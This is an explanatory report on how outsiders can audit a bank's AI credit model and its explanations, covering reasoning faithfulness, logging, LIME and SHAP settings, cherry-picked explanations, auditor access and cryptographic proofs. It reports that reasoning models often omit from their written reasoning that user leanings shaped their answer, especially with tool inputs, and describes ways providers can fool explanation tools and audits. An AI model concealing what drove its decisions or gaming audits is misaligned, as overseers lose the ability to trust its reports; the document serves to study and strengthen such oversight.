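A model's reasoning tends to be a less complete record of what shaped its answer when the information came from a tool, as much of an agent's information does. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 models for advice on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied material that revealed the user's own leanings. They checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those leanings, which is a stricter test than checking for a mention. Every model recorded the decision less often when the material came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points.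 Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

The bank's agent is in a situation like the harder conditions, because it receives credit files through a tool and has to draw its own conclusions from them. However, Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can make written reasoning look less faithful than it is, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a long calculation. The agent's written sums are therefore probably a better guide to its decision than the fact that it didn't mention the applicant's postcode.

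The bank could test this by submitting 200 trial applications twice, changing only the postcode. Suppose 20 decisions change and the reasoning mentions the postcode in 5 of those cases, or 25%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. The bank should also submit some applications twice without any change, because an agent that chooses its words partly at random will sometimes reverse its decision on an identical application.

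### Summaries of the reasoning

Some providers withhold the raw reasoning and give customers a summary, which another model may have written. The bank can then log only a summary of the model's own account of its decision. If the postcode appears in the raw reasoning in 70% of the cases where it affected the decision, and the summaries keep 80% of those mentions, the log will include it in only 56% of such cases. A summary could also add a reason that was not in the raw reasoning.

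The rates from the hint tests therefore do not apply to summaries. Young compared the raw reasoning with the final answers, using a rough keyword search, and found that about 88% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 29% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The comparison shows how much of the reasoning can be left out of a later text, although an answer isn't meant to summarise the reasoning.

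The log should at least label each text as raw reasoning, a summary or part of the answer. For a summary, it should also identify the model that wrote it and include a hash of the raw reasoning. If the provider keeps the raw reasoning, an auditor with access to it can later use the hash to check that it is the original, then compare it with the summary.

### What to record with an explanation

To repeat an explanation, the auditor needs the application as the model received it and five further items.

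| Item | Example from the bank's log | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of version 4's weights | The auditor explains a retrained model |
| Tool version | Hashes of the SHAP library and the libraries it uses | An update changes the result |
| Settings | KernelSHAP with 2,000 sampled sets | A rerun with fewer samples is less accurate |
| Random seed | 8841 | A rerun samples other sets and may rank the reasons differently |
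| Reference data | Hash of a file of 100 past applicants | The comparison is with different people |

The model version matters even if retraining hardly affects the model's accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports on 50 models trained on the same data with only the random seed changed. For 23% of feature pairs, the models did not consistently agree on which feature was more important.

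The bank has to record which release of the SHAP library it used, even if the library is signed. This detail is easy to overlook. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training language models, describes a result that the developers could not reproduce because of a library update, though the difference looked like random variation. The developers now record the versions of the model and the main software, and a hash of the evaluation script.

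To save time, some people condense the reference data from thousands of past applicants into a few typical ones. Hwang and colleagues found that this makes SHAP values steadier from run to run, but can also make them differ from the values for the full data. The bank should therefore keep the condensed file and record how it was made.

Logging the seed makes an explanation repeatable but no more accurate, because a rerun with the same seed reproduces the same sampling error. If the bank ran the estimator with 20 seeds and logged all the results, the auditor could see whether debt ranked first in all 20 runs or only in 11.

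### What developers log in practice

In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for explanation, fairness, privacy or security. Explanation libraries were the most common, appearing in 47 projects. The researchers then sampled 340 of the projects' logging statements (the lines of code that write log entries) and classified what each one recorded.

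| What the statement recorded | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly general or debugging messages | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

None of the statements fell into a category for explanations. Some projects may save explanations elsewhere, just as one credit-risk project wrote its fairness results to a separate file. An auditor could use such a file, but the hash chain and witnesses that protect the log would not cover it. The sample is also weak evidence about banks, whose code is rarely public.

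The researchers emailed 2,735 contributors to the projects and received 22 replies, too few to represent developers in general. Nineteen of the 22 agreed that logging for transparency and explainability is crucial to an audit. Only two said they considered, documented or logged SHAP values.

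## What outsiders can and cannot check about a provider's explanations

An auditor needs the explanation tool to run most of the tests in the previous section, and sometimes also needs a copy of the model that can be deliberately damaged. A rejected loan applicant has neither and receives only a decision and a reason from the bank, which would much rather cite her debt than her postcode. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that such explanations are unsuited to situations where the provider's and recipient's interests conflict, because no single explanation of a model's decision is the correct one. A provider can therefore choose reasons that nobody can contest, even without tampering with the tool.

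### The choices inside LIME

LIME, one of the most popular explanation tools, leaves many choices to whoever runs it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any model by fitting a much simpler one to its behaviour around a single case. It works in four steps:

1. Describe the case as a short list of parts that a person can understand and that the tool can switch on or off, such as the words of a text.
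2. Create variants of the case by switching off random parts, and run the model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, keeping at most K parts, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

For the bank's two-input model, "switching off" debts means replacing them with the average applicant's debts. The table uses the same risks as the SHAP example, sets the width to 1, and takes D² to be the number of replaced inputs.

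| Variant | Risk of default | D² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant as she is | 31% | 0 | 1 |
| Job history replaced | 28% | 1 | 0.37 |
| Debts replaced | 19% | 1 | 0.37 |
| Both replaced | 10% | 2 | 0.14 |

The best-fitting linear model attributes 13.6 points to debt and 4.6 to job history. With a width of 0.5, the figures are 12.1 and 3.1, close to the simple replacement tool's results. As the width grows, they approach 15 and 6, the SHAP values. All of these results are correct, but they reflect different choices about how far from the applicant to look.

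The width can also change which reason comes first. Suppose the applicant owes $40,000, and the model's risk estimate stays the same until debt falls below $25,000, then drops sharply. If the bank measures distance in dollars and sets the width at $5,000, a variant with debts of $25,000 has a weight of about 0.0001. Debt then hardly seems to matter, and job history ranks first. With a width of $20,000, the same variant has a weight of 0.57, and debt may well rank first.

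Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that LIME finds meaningful features when the model is linear, but that poor settings can make it miss important ones. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that an input's coefficient can cancel out to zero at certain kernel widths. So a zero for postcode would not prove that the model ignores postcode, even though LIME gives ignored inputs a coefficient of about zero. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that there is no agreed way to set the width and that LIME can give conflicting results between runs.

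| What the provider chooses | How it can affect the bank's explanation |
|---|---|
| The list of parts | If postcode is not on the list, it cannot appear as a reason |
| The number of variants and the random seed | With few variants, the ranking may change from run to run |
| The distance measure and the width | Debt can move from last place to first |
| The maximum number of reasons, K | With a limit of three, a postcode in fourth place disappears |

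None of this matters much to people looking for faults in their own model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a program that was 94% accurate at telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. But a provider may prefer that nobody finds the fault, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that such a provider can make both tools report harmless reasons for a biased model's decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how well the linear model fits, but the applicant would have to rely on the bank for that figure too.

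### Why one explanation cannot expose a false reason

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, analyse what a customer can learn from a model that she can reach only through a company's service. They compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but will not say so, and may blame their shoes instead.

Suppose a model's inputs are divided into legitimate ones and discriminatory ones, where "discriminatory" means any input the provider does not want to admit using. The model is legitimate if changing only the discriminatory inputs never changes its decision. Suppose also that the reason given in an explanation must lead to the same decision in every case where it applies. An applicant to a bank can check that the stated reason is true of her and fits the decision she received, but she can't check whether the bank applies it to anyone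 else.

Suppose a bank can legitimately consider only whether an applicant's debts are high or low and whether her job history is long or short. That makes four kinds of applicant and 2⁴ = 16 possible legitimate rules for approving or refusing them. Eight of those rules lead to refusal for an applicant with high debts and a short job history. If the bank refused such an applicant because of her postcode, it could cite any of the eight, and the explanation would fit everything she can see.

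The same holds for any number of inputs. For every legitimate rule that refuses this applicant, there is an opposite rule that approves her, so exactly half of all legitimate rules match any one decision. A single decision and its explanation are therefore always consistent with some legitimate model, and the applicant cannot tell from them that the stated reason is false. In the terms of Zhao's lemma, she has the same records in the history where the bank used her debts as in the one where it used her postcode.

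### Why more queries help only slowly

People who suspect a bouncer of racial discrimination can send two visitors who differ only in skin colour. Le Merrer and Trédan call the equivalent for a model an incoherent pair: two applications with the same legitimate inputs but different decisions. One such pair proves that the model uses something other than those inputs. Every model that relies on discriminatory inputs has at least one, so testing all possible applications would find it, but even 24 yes-or-no inputs allow 16.8 million different applications.

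To see how common such pairs are, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 bank customers by 24 features. They replaced customers' discriminatory features with those of other customers and counted how often the decision changed. The table shows three of their five tests and the number of pairs an outsider would need to check to find at least one incoherent pair, calculated with the sampling formula from the section on recomputation.

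| Features exchanged | Decisions that changed | Pairs for a 99% chance | Pairs for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |
| Foreign status only | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| Sex and marital status only | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |

Le Merrer and Trédan say the figures in the last column are required for 99% confidence, but the formula gives those figures only for 99.9%.

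Sending more queries raises the chance of finding an incoherent pair only slowly, because each pair tests one combination of inputs. If such pairs are ten times rarer, finding one takes about ten times as many tests, as with false entries in a log. Finding none does not prove that none exist. A provider can also limit the number of queries or block people who send too many.

Blatant discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a bank approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, and everyone it approves in the second group would also be approved if they belonged to the first. Then one pair in ten is incoherent, and testing 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. A consumer group could test that many, but an applicant who can apply only once could not.

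### Checking explanations against pooled decisions

Outsiders who can't send test applications can still collect real ones. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many decisions and explanations a regulator or a group of customers would have to pool to find out whether the explanations match the model.

In their framework, an explanation of a decision on applicant x has two parts, a local region Rₓ that contains x and a simple model gₓ that is supposed to imitate the real model f inside that region. For example, the bank might explain a refusal by saying that it refuses people with debts above $30,000 and less than two years in their job. The region contains everyone who fits that description, and the simple model always answers "refuse". Four quantities describe how good such explanations are and how widely they apply:

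- The **local loss** is the share of people in the region for whom gₓ and f disagree. If 40 of the pooled applicants fit the description and the bank approved two of them, the estimated local loss is 5%.
- The **explainability loss**, L_γ, is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses. With γ at 10%, the explanation above is acceptable.
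- The **local mass** is the share of the whole population that falls inside the region.
- The **locality**, λ, is the smallest local mass of any of the explanations.

The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss. She allows an error of ε₂ in the result and a relative error of ε₁ in the threshold. The lower bound applies when both allowances are below 1/48 and γ is below 1/3, under mild assumptions about the data. Let ε be the larger of the two allowances. Then for any method the auditor might use, and any sufficiently small λ, some model and some set of explanations with locality λ will give her a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the number of pooled cases is no more than

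n = c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are positive constants. The upper bound shows that one particular method succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. As the allowances shrink, both bounds become inversely proportional to λ, so halving the size of the regions roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

The auditor can test an explanation only on people who fall inside its region. If a region holds 4% of the population, about 40 of 1,000 cases will fall inside it. But if an explanation applies only to people who match the applicant on 30 independent yes-or-no features, each of which splits the population evenly, its region holds a 2⁻³⁰ share of the population. The auditor would then need about 1.07 billion cases to expect one person in the region, and one person would give her very little information about the local loss. With a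 threshold of 10% and a generous ε₁ of 0.5, the second term of the upper bound is 10,000 cases for regions of 4% and about 430 billion for regions of 2⁻³⁰.

Small regions are sometimes unavoidable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple dataset of three nested spheres in d dimensions. A linear explanation at any point of the outer sphere has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d), which is less than one in a billion when d is 20. They also expect LIME's regions for images to be extremely small, but they base this on published examples and did not measure it. Explanations such as "debts above $30,000" can still be auditable when the data have few features.

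The lower bound describes the worst case, so a particular bank's explanations may be easier to check. It also assumes that the auditor cannot choose which cases she sees. If the bank let her submit invented applications, she could place any number of them inside one region, provided they resembled real ones.

Passing the audit would not make the explanations trustworthy. A bank could achieve a local loss of zero by shrinking every region to a single applicant, but its explanations would then contain no information beyond the decision itself. The framework also excludes methods based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, because they do not specify a region or a local model, so the bounds do not apply to the bank's SHAP explanations. To check those, a group of customers would first need another definition of what it means for an explanation to match the model.

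### Cherry-picked explanations

An explanation can be true and still mislead. Counterfactual explanations name changes to an application that would have reversed the decision, and there are usually many such changes. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application Bob's model rejects. Bob tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He does not tell her that she would also have been accepted if she were a man. Both explanations are correct, but Bob claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, and by that standard he should have given her the second, which has only one.

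They define the provider's procedure as the models it considers, the methods that generate explanations, and a rule that ranks the results. They call an explanation cherry-picked if the procedure can generate a higher-ranked one. This definition of cherry-picking takes the ranking rule as given, so it does not cover a provider that openly adopts a bad rule.

Hinns and colleagues examined how well an auditor could detect cherry-picking at each of three levels of access. In their experiments, the provider avoided explanations that involved sensitive features such as sex and marital status.

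| The auditor's access | What she can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full: code, models, ranking rule and random seeds | Rerun the procedure and look for a higher-ranked explanation | Detection depends on the ranking rule and the number of cases |
| Partial: for example, no seeds or no model | Compare the quality of the explanations with that of her own runs | Ordinary variation between runs often hides the selection |
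| Explanations only | Look for contradictions among them | Detection is infeasible in almost all realistic settings |

With full access, how easily the auditor could spot the selection depended heavily on the provider's stated rule. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by their distance from the original case, the auditor could spot the selection within ten cases. When it claimed to rank them by the number of changed features, many explanations tied for first place, and the auditor could find no evidence of selection in the first ten cases. Only 8 of the first 100 cases had a better explanation that the provider had passed over. At that rate, a random sample of ten cases would miss the selection about 43% of the time.

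Selected explanations are not always worse than the rest, though an auditor with partial access might expect the provider to have passed over better ones. The researchers ran a popular generator with 100 settings of the random seeds, each with and without the sensitive features. In 25 of the 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided those features needed fewer changes on average. This can happen because the generator stops at the first explanation that works, and with fewer features to try it sometimes finds a short one sooner.

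Outsiders who see only a provider's explanations can check them mainly when the provider says it uses a simple type of model. For example, if the explanations imply that a higher income helps women but hurts men, they can't all come from one linear model, because a linear model gives income the same effect for everyone.

Even an outsider with full access can check only the procedure that the provider discloses. The provider may have tried other seeds or ranking rules first without disclosing them, and rerunning the disclosed procedure would not reveal this. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing these choices in advance, through common standards for each industry and seeds set by policy. The bank could record its whole procedure, including the seeds, in its countersigned log before the first decision. The procedure would then allow only one explanation for each applicant, so any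 runs the bank had discarded would not matter.

### What deeper access adds

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model, but they do not specify what kind of access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho later measured how much different kinds of access help with several auditing tasks.

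In one task, the auditor had to tell whether a provider had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers, then trained another network to act as the auditor. They measured how often it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, its result stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score improved the auditor's result by 0.08 on average. Seeing the model's internal activity at three layers also helped. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05.

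In another task, the auditor had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to the model's internals helped little, while more queries and a larger auditor network helped more. This makes sense because the difference depends only on the model's outputs. A regulator that wants to know whether the bank refuses too many women may therefore need to see many of its decisions more than the model's weights. If it doubts a particular answer, though, it needs to see inside the model.

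These classifiers had only five inputs, and none of the tasks involved checking an explanation. In a third task, the auditor had to detect lies told by large language models. With the most data and access, it scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

Auditors usually get limited access. Goyal and colleagues note that in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

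### Hiding which questions count

A provider that knows which queries come from an auditor can treat them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. If a fairness auditor sends 400 queries, half from each of two groups, the provider can hide one percentage point of the difference in approval rates by changing only two answers.

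Their protocol, R²esPIR, keeps the provider from learning which answers the auditor reads:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a short cryptographic digest, which commits it to the table.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and reads only those answers, using private information retrieval.
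4. She calculates the difference between the groups from the answers she has read.

Private information retrieval lets an auditor read an entry in a provider's table without revealing which one. Suppose the table contains the answers 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. She encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the provider. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds the results without decrypting anything. The auditor decrypts the sum, which is 1, the third answer. The provider cannot tell which answer she read because it processed every row in the same way.

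Among the cases she reads, the auditor includes some canaries, whose true answers she already knows, for instance from ordinary customers. If the provider changed m of the N answers in the table, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, the sampling formula gives the chance of catching a change as

P = 1 − (1 − qm/N)^k

Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to make the whole table look fair, with a safety margin in case her sample happens to look worse. To pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to change

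m = (d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min

answers. Here d is the true difference between the groups, ε is the difference the auditor tolerates, and n_min and N_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the table. The square root is the safety margin. The theorem does not prove that a provider making fewer changes would fail.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for seven combinations of dataset and protected group, assuming the provider wanted to hide half of its unfairness. The table shows the results for three of these combinations, with 50 canaries.

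| Data and protected group | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, R²esPIR | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reoffending, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends heavily on what we assume the provider does. In all seven cases, the formula's safety margin exceeds the tolerated difference, so no number of changes would meet the condition. The researchers therefore assumed that the provider would remove the entire difference instead of half, which doubles the share of changed answers. A provider willing to accept some risk of failing could change fewer answers. For race, an ordinary sampling calculation suggests that about 94 changes would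 let it pass four times out of five, and 50 canaries would then catch it about 75% of the time, compared with 68% in the ordinary audit.

The retrieval itself takes little time and data. Reading one answer from a 128 KiB table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took 1.09 milliseconds and 8.2 KiB of data. With an 8 GiB table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These times exclude preparation, in which the provider has to run its model on every candidate and compute the digest.

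The provider still knows all the candidates, so it can adjust its answers across the whole table. The protocol also works poorly when one group is small, as in the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases. It audits only decisions. The bank could store an explanation beside each answer and let the auditor retrieve both, but Godinot and colleagues did not test this. The auditor would then know which explanation the bank had committed to for each case, but would still need a way to check whether it was true. Le Merrer and Trédan called for cryptographic protocols for this purpose in 2019, and later systems such as ExpProof try to provide them.

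An audit also covers only the model that the provider used at the time. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how unfair a company's next model could be if it gave the same answers as the old one on every audited case. In the worst case, the difference between the groups can grow by at least

(N − B) / s_max

where N is the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the difference, B is the number of audited cases, and s_max is the size of the larger group. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants in two equal groups and approves half of each. It could widen the difference by approving the 2,500 it refused in one group and refusing the 2,500 it approved in the other, so N is 5,000. After an audit of 500 cases, the difference could still grow by 90 percentage points, and after an audit of 4,000 by 20. The calculation assumes that the company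 can deploy any model at all, and the real models in the researchers' tests allowed smaller changes. If the bank had committed to its model before the audit, an auditor who later recomputed a random sample of real decisions would probably notice a change this large.

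## How to prove that an explanation was computed as stated

An auditor who has the bank's weights, settings and seeds can rerun an explanation and compare the results. A rejected applicant has none of these, and the bank won't give her its scoring model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bank could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each explanation, so that the applicant can check the calculation without seeing the model. The explanations come from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scoring model's outputs on variants of her application.

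### What the bank commits to and what it proves

In the commitment phase, which happens once, the bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights and another to a secret random number. The model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its units) is public. LIME's settings can be public too, or the bank can commit to them.

The query phase happens for every applicant. She sends her application and a random number of her own, and the bank returns a decision, a short list of reasons and a proof. The proof covers five statements:

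1. The committed model gives this decision for this application.
2. The variants follow from the two random numbers by the declared rule.
3. The committed model gives the answers that LIME used for those variants.
4. The linear model fits those answers almost as well as any could.
5. The listed reasons are the ones with the largest coefficients.

The applicant's computer checks the proof against the published commitments. The score and the explanation both have to use the weights behind the same commitment, so the bank can't score her with one model and explain the refusal with another.

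### Random numbers from both sides

LIME creates its variants at random, so a bank that controlled the random numbers could rerun the tool until debt came out as the main reason. ExpProof prevents this by adding the bank's secret number r_p to the applicant's number r_v:

k = r_p + r_v

The sum wraps around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock. Poseidon, a hash function that takes little computation inside proofs, then turns the key k into as many random values as LIME needs.

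Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99, the bank has committed to 37, and only the key 22 would produce variants that put debt first. The bank needs the applicant to send 85, because 37 + 85 = 122, which wraps around to 22. If she picks her number at random, she has a 1 in 100 chance of sending 85. She can't control the variants either, because she doesn't know the bank's number.

This protection fails if the bank's website picks the applicant's number for her. It is also weaker if the bank can report a technical fault and ask for a new number, since that gives it a second draw. Her own software should generate the number and send the same one again if she has to resubmit.

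### Checking the fit without repeating it

Leaving out the weights for distance, LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimise

p(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ)² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|

zᵢ is variant i, yᵢ is the model's answer to it, and n is the number of variants. The last term, weighted by α, pushes small coefficients to zero, which keeps the explanation short. Software usually finds the minimum through many rounds of small improvements, and proving every round would take a lot of computation.

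The bank instead solves the problem outside the proof and supplies a second set of numbers, v, as evidence that its solution is good. These numbers belong to what mathematicians call the dual problem:

d(v) = Σᵢ vᵢyᵢ − (n/2) Σᵢ vᵢ²

For each input j, the sum of vᵢzᵢⱼ over all variants must lie between −α and α. Any v that meets this condition gives a d(v) no higher than the lowest possible p(w). The p(w) of the bank's solution can therefore exceed that minimum by at most p(w) − d(v), which is called the duality gap.

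Take an invented case with one input, debt, which equals 1 in both of two variants. The model's answers are 4 and 2, and α is 1. The two formulas become:

- p(w) = ¼[(4 − w)² + (2 − w)²] + |w|
- d(v) = 4v₁ + 2v₂ − v₁² − v₂², with v₁ + v₂ between −1 and 1

The bank submits w = 2 and v = (1, 0). Both formulas give 3, so no other coefficient can give a lower p, and the check takes only a few multiplications. If the bank claimed w = 0.5 to make debt look less important, p would be 4.125. No permitted v gives more than 3, so the gap would be at least 1.125 and the proof would fail.

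The proof must allow a small gap, because proof software calculates with whole numbers and rarely reaches the exact minimum. With a maximum gap of 0.01, any coefficient from about 1.86 to 2.14 would pass in this example, so the bank could still reorder two reasons that are almost tied. The maximum gap is one of the public settings, so a critic can at least object if it is too large.

### Versions of LIME and their costs

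Yadav and colleagues tested four versions of LIME. Each version drew variants of the application either evenly from a box around it or from a bell curve centred on it, and either gave nearby variants more weight or weighted them all equally.

None of these versions helps an applicant who is far from the bank's limit for approval. The bank's model refuses every variant of the application, so LIME's linear model has no difference to explain. For such cases the researchers adapted a method they call BorderLIME. It moves away from the application in several random directions, in small fixed steps, until the decision changes. It then runs LIME at the nearest point where that happens. This explanation describes someone on the border between approval and refusal, who may differ a good deal from the applicant.

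The tests used three standard datasets: Adult (14 features), German Credit (20) and Credit (23). The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than 700 parameters, and the random forests had five or six decision trees. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places reduced their accuracy by about 1%. Each explanation used 300 variants and listed five reasons. The averages in the table are for the bell curve with equal weights.

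| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

For neural networks and all four versions of LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 KB. The applicant could check it on a phone. The bank would need much more computing time, since producing proofs for 10,000 refusals at 1.5 minutes each would keep a 64-core server like the one in the tests busy for about ten days.

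The researchers measured fidelity by counting how often the linear model and the real one agreed on 1,000 points near the application. The four versions of LIME scored too similarly to rank. For BorderLIME, drawing variants from a bell curve was clearly better than spreading them evenly, which needed three times as many variants to match it on two of the datasets. BorderLIME was at least as accurate as LIME, but its proofs took about four times as long. The researchers favour LIME with the bell curve and equal weights.

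Using 5,000 variants raised agreement in every case, but if proving time grew in proportion, a proof for a neural network would take about 20 minutes instead of 1.17. Agreement can also overstate how useful an explanation is. Where the model refuses every similar applicant, an explanation that always answers "refuse" gets a perfect score but gives the applicant no information.

### What the proof leaves open

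A valid proof establishes that the committed model made the decision and that the declared version of LIME produced the reasons, using the same model and variants nobody picked. Yadav and colleagues write in *ExpProof* that their system deals only with verification, and that explanations also need to be faithful, stable and resistant to manipulation. A lay summary of the paper on the conference's website goes further and describes the explanations as "truthful".

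If the declared settings make LIME overlook the postcode, the bank can prove the misleading result as easily as a good one. Faithfulness tests on the committed model would supply the missing evidence. A provider might also have trained the model to produce harmless-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a proof of training, which shows how the weights were produced. Such proofs are becoming faster. For language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds on a 512-token challenge, plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. Even with a proof of training, someone would still have to examine the training data.

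The auditor should also draw new test cases after the bank has committed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a provider knows the test cases beforehand, its model can score over 99% in a cryptographic audit and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

A proof also covers only one decision. Yadav and colleagues list among their guarantees that the bank uses the same model for all customers, but an applicant can verify this only for herself. The bank could show another applicant a different commitment, or use a different model for people who never ask for a proof. Entering the commitment in a log that witnesses countersign addresses the problem of different commitments. To address the use of a different model, the bank has to supply a proof with every decision, as in the procedure that Luck and colleagues describe, and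 someone has to count the proofs. If the bank's outgoing mail includes 10,000 refusal letters but there are only 9,200 proofs, nobody outside the bank knows which model made the other 800 decisions.

The proof also doesn't show that the application is accurate. The input is a public part of the proof, so the applicant can compare it with her own papers, but she may find it hard to disprove a credit bureau's error about someone she has never heard of. A signature from the bureau would at least show where the figure came from.

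Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026), in *Cognitive oracles*, use signatures this way in a system that rewards landowners for preserving vegetation. A trusted source signs each satellite image with its place and time, and a program on a blockchain checks the signature before a model compares the image with an earlier one. In the prototype, the only public value in the proof is the model's score. The researchers note that a real system would also need to include the image's hash and a request number, or someone could submit a valid proof that belongs to another image.

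### Proving what each data source contributed

*ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tackles a much larger calculation than ExpProof's, one that shows how much each data source contributed to a model's performance. In its example, hospitals sell patient data to a drug company for $1 million. A marketplace operator divides the money according to the Shapley value of each hospital's records, and could quietly move 5% of it from a small hospital to a large client. The other parties can't recompute the shares because the records are private.

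Computing exact Shapley values would require retraining the model on every combination of records. The usual shortcut, KNN-Shapley, scores a record by how well it predicts the labels of the nearest test cases. But a proof of KNN-Shapley would have to cover the distance between every training record and every test case, and the ranking of those distances.

Wang and colleagues replace the distances with counts. Random hash functions, which tend to give similar records the same result, sort the records into buckets, and a record earns a score only for test cases in its own bucket. The score depends on M, the number of training records in the bucket, and M⁺, the number of those that have the same label as the test case. With H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, and M at least 2, the scores are:

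- H/M − (M⁺ − 1)(H − 1) / (M(M − 1)) for a record with the same label
- −M⁺(H − 1) / (M(M − 1)) for a record with a different label

Suppose a bucket holds four patients, three of whom responded to a drug as the test patient did. Those three records each score 0.34, and the fourth scores −0.27. The scores add up to 0.75, the share of records in the bucket whose label matches the test patient's. The system averages such scores over all test cases and several independent sets of buckets.

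The hospitals and the buyer first commit to their data, and the operator then proves that the scores follow from the committed data. The table shows four of the twelve datasets in the tests.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 5,404 | 5 | 6.2 s | 356 MB |
| vehicle | 10,000 | 100 | 135 s | 680 MB |
| mnist | 60,000 | 768 | 1,445 s | 1,164 MB |
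| cifar10 | 50,000 | 768 | 2,274 s | 1,222 MB |

Checking a proof took less than 4.6 seconds on every dataset, but even the smallest proof was more than 25,000 times the size of ExpProof's. A direct proof of KNN-Shapley exhausted a server's 256 GB of memory on five of the twelve datasets.

Most of the speed comes from choosing a calculation that is easy to prove. In a separate test, proving bucket membership pair by pair instead of through counts raised the proving time from 11.9 to 129.5 seconds. Removing either of the other two optimisations raised it to less than 15 seconds.

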